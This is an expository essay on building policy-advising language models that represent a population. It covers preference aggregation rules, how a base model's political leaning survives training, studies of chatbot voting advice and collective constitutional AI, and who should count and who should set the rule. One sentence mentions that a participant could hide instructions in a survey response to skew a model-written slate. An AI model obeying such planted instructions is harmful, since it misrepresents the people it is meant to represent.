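In the example with 51 and 49 adults, the lottery always picks A, because a Condorcet winner gets all the probability. In the cycle with 40, 35 and 25 adults, it picks A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. Against B, for instance, A's advantage contributes 0.5 × 0.30, which cancels the −0.3 × 0.50 from B's advantage over C. In this cycle, Borda always chooses B, the option the lottery picks least often.

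Gölz and colleagues compared the rules by how well each serves people on average, in the worst case. They assume that people usually choose the answer they like better, and a parameter *β* sets how reliably they do. At *β* = 5, someone who likes one answer as much as possible and the other not at all picks the first 99.3% of the time. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the method achieves, so 1 is perfect.

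| Method | Worst-case distortion for large *β* | When training also keeps the model close to its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about *β*/2 | about *β*/2 |
| Ordinary reward training | at least about *β* | at least exponential in *β*, or unlimited |

No method can guarantee distortion below about *β*/2 if each person supplies one comparison. At *β* = 5, even Nash learning can guarantee only about 40% of the best possible average satisfaction. Distortion in ordinary training has no upper limit when the builder samples the two answers in a pair together instead of independently. These figures are for the least favourable populations, and typical results may be much closer together.

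Maximal lotteries have two other advantages. If two separate groups of people both arrive at the same lottery, the combined group does too, and exact duplicates of an answer don't disturb the result. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that no other rule that picks by chance satisfies both the first condition and a slightly stronger version of the second. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

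Nash learning can make a policy model inconsistent. When majority preferences form a cycle, the model may tell one user that the country wants a basic income and the next that it wants no change. A builder could instead show users the probability of each answer. Nash learning also doesn't protect minorities, since a 51 percent majority gets its way every time, as it does under plain majority comparison.

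### Slates and generative social choice

A slate is a set of several statements, each representing a similar number of people, rather than a single winner. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues developed a method in which a language model writes the statements, so they aren't limited to options listed beforehand.

With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement represents about *n*/*k* people. The method aims for what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, which treats any group of at least *n*/*k* people as large enough to deserve a statement. A slate fails this test if there is another statement that everyone in such a group would rate at or above some level, while they all rate their assigned statements below that level.

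For 100 people and five statements, the procedure works as follows:

1. Ask the language model for a statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible. More exactly, it should maximise the 20th-highest rating.
2. Predict how every person would rate it.
3. Assign the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and set them aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining people until there are five statements.

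If the language model performs the first two steps perfectly, the slate always passes. Suppose instead that a group of 20 would all rate some missing statement at 5 or higher, but rate their assigned statements below 5. Consider the first round in which any of them received a statement. All 20 were still available when that round began, so the procedure could have chosen the missing statement, which all 20 would rate at 5 or higher. The statement it did choose must therefore have been rated at 5 or higher by everyone assigned to it. That includes at least one member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

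With a slate of two for the 51 adults who prefer A and the 49 who prefer B, the procedure selects A first and assigns it to 50 of its supporters. It then selects B for the last supporter of A and the 49 others, because B is the best policy for the least satisfied of these 50. One supporter of A gets their second choice, and everyone else gets their first.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a country's opinions don't fit into a prompt. Fish and colleagues proved that if preferences can take any form, no procedure can guarantee a representative slate with a manageable number of requests when each request covers at most an eighth of the people. If opinions have some structure, for example if they vary along a few dimensions such as religious or economic views, random samples are enough, and their size doesn't depend on the population. But the sample size in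 the proof grows with $k^4$, where $k$ is the number of statements in the slate. For five statements, $k^4$ is 625, which is then multiplied by other factors.

Real language models also perform the steps imperfectly. GPT-4o predicted people's ratings of unseen statements with an average error of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and it put 86.7% of pairs of unequal ratings in the right order. It was worse at finding groups who could agree, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group. They then generated several statements and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. This takes many calls to the model, as *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) also points out.

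In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They recruited 100 US residents through an online platform, matching the country by gender and voting behaviour in the 2020 presidential election. Participants described their views in their own words and rated five example statements. The resulting slate had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one expressing discomfort with abortion but support for legal abortion in cases of special hardship.

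A second sample of 100 residents rated the slate and a second slate of five statements that GPT-4o had produced from a single prompt containing all the original responses. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| How well the assigned statement captures the person's view | New method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally | 54 | 50 |
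| Excellently | 30 | 28 |
| Very well | 10 | 13 |
| Well | 5 | 6 |
| Moderately or worse | 1 | 3 |

Of 100 people, 84 felt excellently or exceptionally represented. This is a good result given that they had no part in writing the statements, but much of it comes from dividing the public into five groups. The single prompt reached 78, and with samples of 100 a difference of six could be due to chance. The researchers also assigned people after seeing their ratings. Across all ten statements, without any assignment, the average rating was 2.74, between "moderately" and "well".

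The slates differed most clearly in proportionality. For each slate, the researchers looked for groups that a statement from the other slate would have served better, by the representation test's definition. The largest such group had five people for the new method's slate and nine for the single prompt's. A slate would fail only if the group had at least 20 people, so neither failed, though testing statements outside both slates might have revealed a larger group.

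For a policy model, a slate is the most informative of these results, but it leaves the decision open. A user who asks whether the country should restrict abortion gets five positions and the size of the group behind each, which doesn't settle how a member of parliament should vote. A slate can also misrepresent people if the language model is biased or a participant hides instructions in a response. Fish and colleagues therefore suggest that, when the stakes are high, participants should vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate. The slate would stand only if the votes on participants' statements revealed no group of *n*/*k* people that it had failed to represent.

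## What the finished model ends up favouring, and how to measure it

An aggregation rule may give a result of 51% support for a basic income among all adults, but the finished model may still answer "no" when asked about the policy. Training starts from a base model that already favours some answers, and developers limit how much training can change it, because a model trained to maximise its score without such a limit tends to produce odd or repetitive text.

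### How the base model's leaning survives training

For ordinary reward training under ideal conditions, Halpern and colleagues give the end result as

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y*, $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is that probability before reward training, and *r*(*y*) is the answer's score. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger *β* makes the model follow the scores more closely and its starting point less. (The *β* in the training of the Flemish party models works the other way round, so their 0.1 corresponds to 10 here.)

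Suppose there are only two answers, "yes" and "no", and a share *s* of people prefers "yes". A reward model that fits their comparisons perfectly puts the two scores $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ apart, which gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{no})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{no})} \times \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{\beta}$$

The table shows how often a model answers "yes" after training, for one base model that answered "yes" half the time and another that did so a fifth of the time.

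| People in favour | *β* | Base model 50% "yes" | Base model 20% "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 51% | 21% |
| 51% | 10 | 60% | 27% |
| 51% | 100 | 98% | 93% |
| 60% | 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 60% | 10 | 98% | 94% |

With *β* = 10 and the sceptical base model, the finished model usually answers "no" even when 51% of people are in favour. Support must exceed 53.5% before "yes" becomes the likelier answer. Raising *β* to 100 overcomes the inherited leaning, but the model then answers "yes" nearly always, even though the country is almost evenly split. The finished model answers in the same proportions as the people only when the base model has no leaning and *β* = 1.

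The Borda theorem therefore describes how training changes the base model's answers, not which answer the finished model favours. A builder who knows the base model's leaning on a question can cancel it by adding $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{no})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{yes})}$ to the score of "yes". For the sceptical base model and *β* = 10, this correction is 0.14 points, more than three times the 0.04 points that the 51% majority contributes. But nobody can do this in advance for every question a user might ask.

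### What base models start with

Researchers can measure how familiar a base model is with each party's language. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, a study from June 2026, used perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The study covered five base models and the chatbot version of each, using texts in 37 languages from manifestos, national parliaments and the European Parliament.

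For ten of the languages, the researchers ranked five party families by how predictable their manifestos were, with 4 for the most predictable and 0 for the least. If a model predicted all the families equally well, each would average about 2.

| Party family | Average score, range across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
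| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

In the European Parliament texts, the largest base model had nearly the same perplexity for the centre-left group (17.7) as for the centre-right one (17.8), and higher perplexity for the Greens (21.0) and members outside any group (21.7). The pattern therefore isn't simply a preference for the left. Large, mainstream groups seem to get lower perplexity, although the Eurosceptic group Europe of Freedom and Democracy scored 17.9.

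Turning the base models into chatbots hardly changed which groups' text they predicted well. The correlation between a base model's perplexities and its chatbot's was at least 0.97. Fine-tuning on the parties' own texts would target the gap more directly, so it might narrow the gap more than the chatbot training did.

A model may predict a party's phrases accurately and still argue against them. But predictability does affect how well the model handles the party's text. The models tended to produce worse translations for groups whose speeches were harder to predict. A builder in Belgium or Switzerland who translates every platform into one language before training could therefore represent some parties' positions less accurately than others'.

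Party questionnaires come closer to showing which positions a model favours. Before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September 2026, the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had 19 language models each respond to the 38 statements of the local Wahl-O-Mat six times, with the same wording each time. Népszava's *Balra húznak az AI-modellek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the experiment, compares the models' results with the real vote. The AfD won the election with 43.8%, and the CDU came second. In the parliament calculated from the models' answers, neither party had a seat, and the Greens led with 39.5%.

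Part of this contrast seems to come from how the votes were counted. Seven and a half votes out of 19 make 39.5%, which suggests that each model counted as one vote for the party it matched best. A party that came a close second with all 19 models would then get nothing. The agreement percentages are more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the Greens on 86.8% and with the AfD on 34.2%. Grok 4.5, the only model to break the pattern, matched the liberal FDP at 82.4% and the CDU at 81.1%. It was also the only model to agree with the AfD more than half the time. Two builders with identical data could therefore start from very different positions, depending on which company's model they chose.

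The AfD's poor fit with opinion polls in 2025 showed that an election result is also a poor measure of what people think about individual statements. A model that rarely agrees with the AfD could therefore be closer to or further from the public than the vote in Saxony-Anhalt suggests.

### A model's leaning and the quality of its advice

A leaning matters most when a model has to state positions itself, whereas a voting aid only has to get the parties' positions and the matching right. *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools* (2025) examined both before Germany's 2025 election. Ordinary language models' own answers agreed with left-wing parties more than 75% of the time on average. The researchers also compared two AI voting aids with the parties' official Wahl-O-Mat answers. According to their university, TU Dortmund, wahl.chat deviated from a party's position in a quarter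 of cases and wahlweise.info in half. Such errors can mislead voters even if the underlying model has no leaning.

A model's bad voting advice can also favour parties that its own answers don't. Google's models were among the 18 that agreed most with the Greens, the SPD and Die Linke in the Saxony-Anhalt experiment. But *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended the AfD far too often when asked to advise German voters.

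They used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Gemini saw each person's position on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5. It then named the party that person should vote for. For comparison, the researchers calculated how well each party *j* matched each voter:

$$C_j = -\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

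Here $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue *i*, $w_i$ is the importance they give it, and $z_{ij}$ is the party's position according to country experts. The best match is the party whose score is closest to zero.

Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the voters and the formula recommended it to 19%, while just under 15% said they had voted for it. The formula rated Die Linke the best match for 5%, but the party got under 2% of Gemini's recommendations. Most mismatches were between parties in the same political camp. Gemini recommended the AfD to people whom the formula matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and the SPD to people whom the formula matched with Die Linke.

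Gemini and the formula agreed for just under 70% of voters. If people had followed the advice, just over half would have chosen a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had picked themselves, and about 12% would have chosen one further away. The average gain was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. The comparison covers only three issues, and people also have other reasons for their vote.

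Atkinson and Saproza suggest several explanations for the surplus of AfD recommendations, but didn't test them. Gemini's training data may have included more about the AfD than about smaller parties, or Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. It may also favour parties that take a strong stand on the voter's side over parties whose positions are close to the voter's.

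Because of this error, anyone who uses a chatbot to assign people to parties and then counts those parties' platforms would give the AfD about 1.5 times the weight that the formula does. Non-voters are the people a model's builder would most need to assign, but the test doesn't show whether the same error occurs with them. Atkinson and Saproza left non-voters out because there was no vote to compare.

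### Sources the model finds when it answers

A model that searches the web can be influenced by things that neither the weights nor the training controls. In the last week before Japan's lower-house election of February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend one of 11 parties to invented voters (*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, 2026). Their 36,300 requests varied the voter's sex, home region and position on one of 12 issues.

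A single position usually decided the recommendation. When a voter opposed changing Japan's pacifist constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, although Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats also oppose the change. The voter's sex shifted recommendations for the governing Liberal Democrats by at most 7 points. When the voter stated no position, three of the models recommended the Liberal Democrats in 41–50% of cases and the other two mostly refused to choose, so the models had no general preference for the Communists. Four more powerful models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern in March.

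Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources the models could access. The Communist Party's website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, are free and open, while major Japanese newspapers block the programs that collect pages for AI. Party websites, chiefly the Communists', were the main source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. In a separate test, some models often labelled party pages as news.

The explanation doesn't fit all of their results. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet they recommended the Communists to almost every opponent of constitutional change. The increase was 97 and 98 points, compared with 66 for GPT-5 Mini, which relied most on party websites. Citations are an imperfect record of a model's sources, and the Communists' website was also among Grok's most-cited. Still, if open party pages were the main cause, GPT-5 Mini should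 have shown the larger effect.

Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, had five chatbots assess possible future governments of Germany and Saxony-Anhalt. SuperGrok, from xAI, rated the AfD the most effective on nearly half of the economic and social indicators and relied mainly on the AfD's own material. The other four came to very different conclusions. Fratzscher suspects deliberate distortion, but one-sided sources alone can't establish intent, since in the Japanese case models from competing companies converged on one party without any obvious motive.

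A builder can avoid the problem by turning off web search or restricting it to a fixed set of documents. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), an account of the Japanese experiment, suggests that election commissions publish the parties' positions in a comparable, machine-readable form.

### Training on public input

Developers have also tried to make models follow the public's wishes. In the best-known early case, Huang, Liao and colleagues worked with the AI company Anthropic to train a model on principles that members of the public had written (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They used constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers during training against a written list of principles, the constitution. These judgements replace many of the comparisons that people would otherwise make.

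The participants were 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because they had caused data problems in pilot runs. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", leaving 275 statements.

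To select from these, software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement *s* then received a score for group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree with } s \mid g)$$

A statement's score is the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with it. The cut-off was about 0.72, chosen so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. If 98% of a group with 70% of the participants agree with a statement, and 60% of the other group agree, overall support is 87%, but the score is 0.59 and the statement fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

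*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule, which is partly right because a minority too small to form its own group can still lose every vote. But the rule requires much more than a majority and gives the smaller group as much weight as the larger one. It is therefore unsuitable for contested policies. A basic income with 51% support in each group would score 0.26, so neither the policy nor its rejection would enter the constitution.

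The researchers also merged statements that expressed the same idea, so that repetition wouldn't give it extra weight. They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine dimensions, and the two performed equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, the public model tended to reframe the matter positively, where the other refused to answer.

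Because the models were trained the same way, their constitutions are the most likely cause of these differences. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

OpenAI has since consulted the public about rules it wrote. In February 2025, it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and its proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model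 Spec* (2026) says the company is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

People who comment on a finished text tend to stay closer to it than people who write their own, so broad agreement with the Model Spec doesn't mean the public would have written something similar. OpenAI also decided which objections to accept. Like the earlier project, the survey covered how a model should behave, not which policies it should support on anyone's behalf.

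### A test a builder could run

Huang and colleagues changed the constitution and kept the training method the same. A builder of a policy model could use the same design to find out how much the weights and the aggregation rule matter:

1. Survey the constituency on a list of policy statements, and record each group's answers separately, including non-voters'.
2. Set aside some of the statements for testing. Fix everything else: the remaining data, the base model and the training settings.
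3. Train or prompt one version of the model for each combination of weights and rule. Train each version at least twice, to see how much the answers vary by chance.
4. Ask every version the test statements in several wordings, and ask the untrained base model too.
5. Compare the answers with each group's surveyed views.
6. Publish the statements, the wordings and all the differences, including those for the versions the builder rejected.

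The varied wording in the fourth step is essential because a model's answer can change when the question offers "disagree or agree" instead of "agree or disagree", as several studies discussed in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* found. A model that supports a speed limit in one wording and rejects it in another has no stable position to compare with anyone's. For a German model, *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) provides 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements with the official answers of 67 parties. The builder would still have to survey citizens on them, and a base model may have seen the parties' answers in its training data.

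The base model is a control. The table below shows the formula's results, with *β* = 10, for four of the weightings from the invented electorate. The last two columns show how often the trained model would favour a basic income.

| Weighting | Support | Base model 50% "yes" | Base model 20% "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties with seats, by size | 38.8% | 1% | under 1% |
| All parties, by votes | 46.1% | 17% | 5% |
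| All adults equally | 51% | 60% | 27% |
| All parties equally | 66.7% | over 99% | over 99% |

Counting all adults equally favours a basic income, but the base model's leaning reverses the answer. Without the control, someone who saw the 27% might wrongly attribute the model's opposition to the equal weighting. The other weightings give the same answer from either base model, so inherited leanings matter most when the constituency is closely divided.

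The comparison by group matters because errors can cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' views still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%, but it is wrong by 60 points about each group. To catch this in a policy model, the builder would also have to ask it what each group wants.

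The builder must also decide what counts as a match between the model's answers and people's views. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish a model that covers the range of views people hold, one that accurately represents whichever group the user names, and one that gives each answer as often as people do. If a country splits 51 to 49 in favour of "yes", a model that always answers "yes" matches the majority but gives that answer 49 percentage points too often. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the builder promised to report the majority's answer or the distribution of opinion.

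### Framing, refusals and long conversations

Such a test would miss much of what users see. A policy model could answer "agree" on a basic income, then give one argument for it and five against. Its recorded position would match the constituency's, but a reader might come away opposed. To detect this, the builder could ask members of each group to read complete answers and judge how fairly the answers present the group's reasons.

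Refusals can hide a political pattern as well. In the Japanese experiment, GPT-5 Mini declined to recommend a party to 21% of voters with right-leaning positions and 16% of those with left-leaning ones. It declined for 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. If a tester calculates agreement only from the questions a model answers, a model that avoids one side's issues can look balanced. Testers should therefore report refusals as a separate outcome for each statement.

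Fixed questions also differ from real conversations, in which users mention their own opinions, object to answers and return to a subject days later. Atkinson and Saproza expect earlier conversations to influence a chatbot's voting advice. A builder can add test conversations in which a supporter and an opponent of a policy each press the model to agree. If the model agrees with both, it isn't representing the constituency to either of them.

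## Who should count, and who may set the rule

A builder can test whether a model follows its constituency's preferences, but not whether that constituency is the right one. A vote can't settle this either, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. They formulated it for states, but anyone who decides whom a model represents has to solve a small version of it.

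### Voters, citizens, subjects and the affected

The narrowest option is to count only people who voted. A wider one is to count everyone entitled to vote, which means accepting each country's electoral law. New Zealand lets permanent residents vote in parliamentary elections after a year in the country, while Denmark requires citizenship, so this option would include many resident foreigners in New Zealand and exclude them in Denmark.

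Philosophers have proposed two still wider answers. As Valentini explains in *Who Should Decide?*, the all-subjected principle gives a say to all and only those subjected to a decision, and the all-affected principle gives a say to all and only those affected by it.

The table shows how the four answers apply to the invented electorate plus three added groups. A basic income is favoured by 3 of the 10 resident foreigners, 14 of the 20 children (parents answer for the youngest), and 3 of the 15 people in a neighbouring country who sell goods in the electorate's country.

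| Who counts | People | In favour | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who voted | 76 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Plus non-voters: everyone entitled to vote | 100 | 51 | 51% |
| Plus resident foreigners | 110 | 54 | 49.1% |
| Plus children: everyone subject to the laws | 130 | 68 | 52.3% |
| Plus people abroad: everyone affected | 145 | 71 | 49.0% |

Each added group reverses the answer. Real groups will seldom line up so awkwardly, but a builder can't know that without asking them.

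According to the all-affected principle, people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Applying the principle is difficult because it requires knowing whom a decision affects. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues that this depends on what gets decided, which in turn depends on who decides. To avoid this circularity, he would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world.

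*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. It adds that if people get a say because of their interests, it is not obvious that everyone's say should be equal. Someone whose rent depends on a policy has more at stake than someone who will barely notice it. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a narrower version that includes people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the authority and capacity to take. This version would still give the foreign traders a say on whether to introduce a basic income, if the higher taxes would foreseeably hurt their sales.

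The all-subjected principle includes everyone who lives under the law. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* argues that it picks out the wrong people whether "subjected" means legally bound or coerced. Tourists, for example, would be included if it means legally bound, because they must obey the speed limit. According to *Proximity Principle Adieu*, people who use the principle to defend today's franchise tend to abandon the principle quickly when they learn how far it would extend the vote.

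Children are subject to the law and affected by it, yet *Defining the demos* argues that democracy is about people's agency, so only agents can have a vote. Others' interests should instead limit what voters may do. This is convincing for a baby, because a parent would have to supply the baby's view on a basic income and would in effect vote twice, but much less so for a 16-year-old, who can answer a survey as well as most adults.

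Song argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that the state should set the boundary of who counts, because democracy needs political equality, some solidarity and a clear link between representatives and the people they answer to, and states are where these exist. This is a good reason for a model that advises a national parliament to start by counting everyone entitled to vote, since they can dismiss that parliament.

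Unlike a state, a policy model can have a different constituency for every question. It could count the preferences of foreign commuters on road tolls but not on schools. But the builder then has to judge who is affected by each question, and could choose the constituency that gives a preferred answer. The political theorist David Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that three things have to be settled together: where and to whom decisions apply, who belongs to the deciding body, and which issues it may decide. A builder can follow this advice by publishing the constituency and the list of issues together, before collecting any answers.

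### What staying at home means

Whether non-voters should count depends partly on why they didn't vote. They may be content to let others decide, protesting against the parties or the whole system, or unable to vote on the day. Counting non-voters adds the preferences of people who couldn't vote, but it also overrides the choice of anyone who deliberately left the decision to others.

Suppose the 24 non-voters in the invented electorate divide evenly among these reasons, and that 4 of the contented, 6 of the protesters and 6 of those who couldn't vote support a basic income. If the builder adds only those who couldn't vote, support is 41 of 84, or 48.8%. Adding the protesters as well makes it 47 of 92, or 51.1%. Whether the model shows majority support then depends on whether people who rejected the election would want to be counted in a model that replaces it.

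There is a good argument for counting all non-voters. People who decline to choose a party can still have a view on a speed limit, and the law binds them as much as anyone else. The argument against is that an estimate of their views based on other people's answers is not something they said. Much of this conflict goes away if the model describes non-voters instead of speaking for them. For example, saying "In surveys, two thirds of non-voters favour a basic income" needs no more permission than a census does, but saying "Non-voters demand a basic income" needs some. A survey can also ask non-voters why they abstained and whether they want their answers to count.

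### Authorisation and the chance to object

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the classic work on the subject, distinguishes several meanings of representation. People may authorise a representative in advance or hold one to account afterwards. A representative body may resemble the population, as a good sample does. A representative may also act in people's interests while remaining responsive to them. A policy model built on a careful survey resembles the population well, but that doesn't give anyone the right to act on people's behalf.

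Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) deals with representatives whom nobody elected. Someone who claims that a person or thing represents a group also describes that group, and the description may be inaccurate. The claim can be legitimate if the people it concerns accept it, provided they could have learned of it and rejected it. The Synthetic Party's claim to represent Danish non-voters fails this test because few of them have heard of it, so we can't infer anything from their silence. Voters at least had the chance to authorise Gaitana in an election, but they didn't do so.

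A builder can apply both ideas by publishing the model's positions to the constituency before anyone else uses them, giving its members a way to object, and agreeing in advance how many objections are needed to withdraw a position.

An authorised model could be designed to act as either a delegate or a trustee, an old distinction that *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies to AI representatives. A delegate does what constituents would do, while a trustee uses independent judgment, as Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would. The weights and rules in a policy model normally serve a delegate. A trustee model could oppose a policy that 80% of people want because it predicts that they will regret it. Burke's constituents could vote him out, and in 1780, facing defeat in Bristol, he withdrew from the contest. A trustee model without a similar check would put its developer's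 view of people's interests above their own view.

### Models that settle the rule unasked

Language models often choose an aggregation rule without being asked. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models 2,000 cases in which two users had to choose one of five options together, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings. In 1,200 of the cases, two common rules select different options. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. In one case, the users rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but D leaves the less satisfied user better off.

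Each model received every case three times. One request left the rule open, one said the users would decide how to trade off their preferences, and one let the model decide. The table shows how often the model recommended a single option when the rules disagreed.

| Model | Rule left open | Users keep the choice | Model may choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% |
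| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% |

When the users kept the choice of approach, the models nearly always explained which option each approach favoured and asked which one to use. Under the same instruction, they still made a recommendation in 83–100% of cases where both users had the same favourite, so they weren't simply refusing to recommend anything.

The models didn't follow a predictable rule when left to decide. With the invented ratings, GPT and Qwen chose the highest total about 80% of the time and Claude 53%. With the film ratings, GPT chose it 58% of the time, Qwen 86% and Claude 41%. Repeating the same prompt changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Yet all three models applied either rule perfectly when Du named it.

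Du studied two people rating five options, which is a much smaller problem than representing a country, and didn't test political questions. Still, a builder who pastes six party platforms into a chatbot and asks for "a position that represents everyone" leaves the rule open in the same way. The builder could name the rule by adding one sentence to the prompt.

### Developers, parliaments, assemblies and users

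Someone still has to choose which rule to name. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should have a say at every stage of development, from whether to build a system at all to the data, the training goals and the sources it consults once in use. They treat an AI system as a function

$$f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) = Y$$

where *X* is the question, $P_i$ is what person *i* has said they want, and *Y* is the answer. This makes it possible to test for standard properties of voting rules. One is that stating your preferences should never get you an answer you like less than if you had said nothing. Another test compares *Y* with the answer the system gives when it ignores everyone's preferences. If everybody prefers the second answer, consulting the public has made things worse. Equal treatment is a less useful test, because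 a system that ignores everyone treats them all equally.

Bachmann and colleagues recognise that some people may deserve more weight than others at some stages, and want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set those weights. They don't design the council. For numerical thresholds, they suggest taking the median of people's proposals. The median would also work for setting a non-voter's weight. In the invented electorate, "yes" wins if that weight is above 0.75. Suppose five council members propose 0, 0.5, 0.6, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.62 and the median is 0.6, so both give "no". If one member exaggerates and proposes 3 instead of 1, the mean rises to 1.02, which changes the answer to "yes", while the median stays at 0.6.

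At present, developers usually set the rule. They know what is technically possible and can act quickly, but the constituency can't vote them out, and a company may prefer whichever weights offend the fewest customers. A parliament is authorised to set the rule and can hold hearings, but it has an interest in the result, since parties with seats would decide whether parties without seats count. In the invented country, the parliamentary majority against a basic income would no longer be a majority in the model if it agreed to count all adults equally.

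A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, has less to gain from any particular weighting. It can include non-voters if the organisers reserve places for them. But an assembly is too small to stand in for the public on close questions. If 51% of a country favours a policy, a majority of a random 101-person assembly will oppose it about 42% of the time. An assembly is better suited to hearing the arguments about weights and choosing a weighting, preferably before anyone knows which policies each one would favour.

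Leaving the choice to users worked in Du's experiment because the decision concerned only the two users. A policy model is usually meant to represent a population rather than the person asking it a question. If every user could set the weight given to non-voters, each could get a different account of what people in the same country want. Users would still benefit from seeing how the answer changes under other weights, as long as the model marks one version as official.

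### A rule for choosing the rule

Whichever body decides needs a rule of its own, and someone has to choose that rule too. The choice isn't easy, because Arrow's theorem shows that no rule has every property people would want. Economists have instead asked which rules would survive a vote on themselves. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson call a constitution self-stable if, under its own rules, the society wouldn't vote to change it. They warn that using the same voting rule for ordinary business and for changing the constitution is "dangerously simplistic", because many societies have no self-stable constitution of that kind.

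Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, shows how a rule can undermine itself. Suppose each person wants to be on the winning side as often as possible, and that future votes are like independent coin tosses. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, a person's chance of being on the winning side is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,P(\text{the others are tied})$$

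If every vote is a coin toss, a voter under majority rule gets the outcome they want 68.75% of the time with five voters and 75% with three. Three of the five therefore gain by excluding the other two, and they have the votes to do it. Gafni proves that, under these assumptions, a dictatorship is the only rule in a broad class that is certain to survive when indifferent voters may go either way. The assumptions are pessimistic, because people also care about fairness and don't treat every vote as a coin toss. But a policy model whose users can change its weights by majority vote still faces this danger. In the invented country, the 76 voters could vote to stop counting the 24 non-voters.

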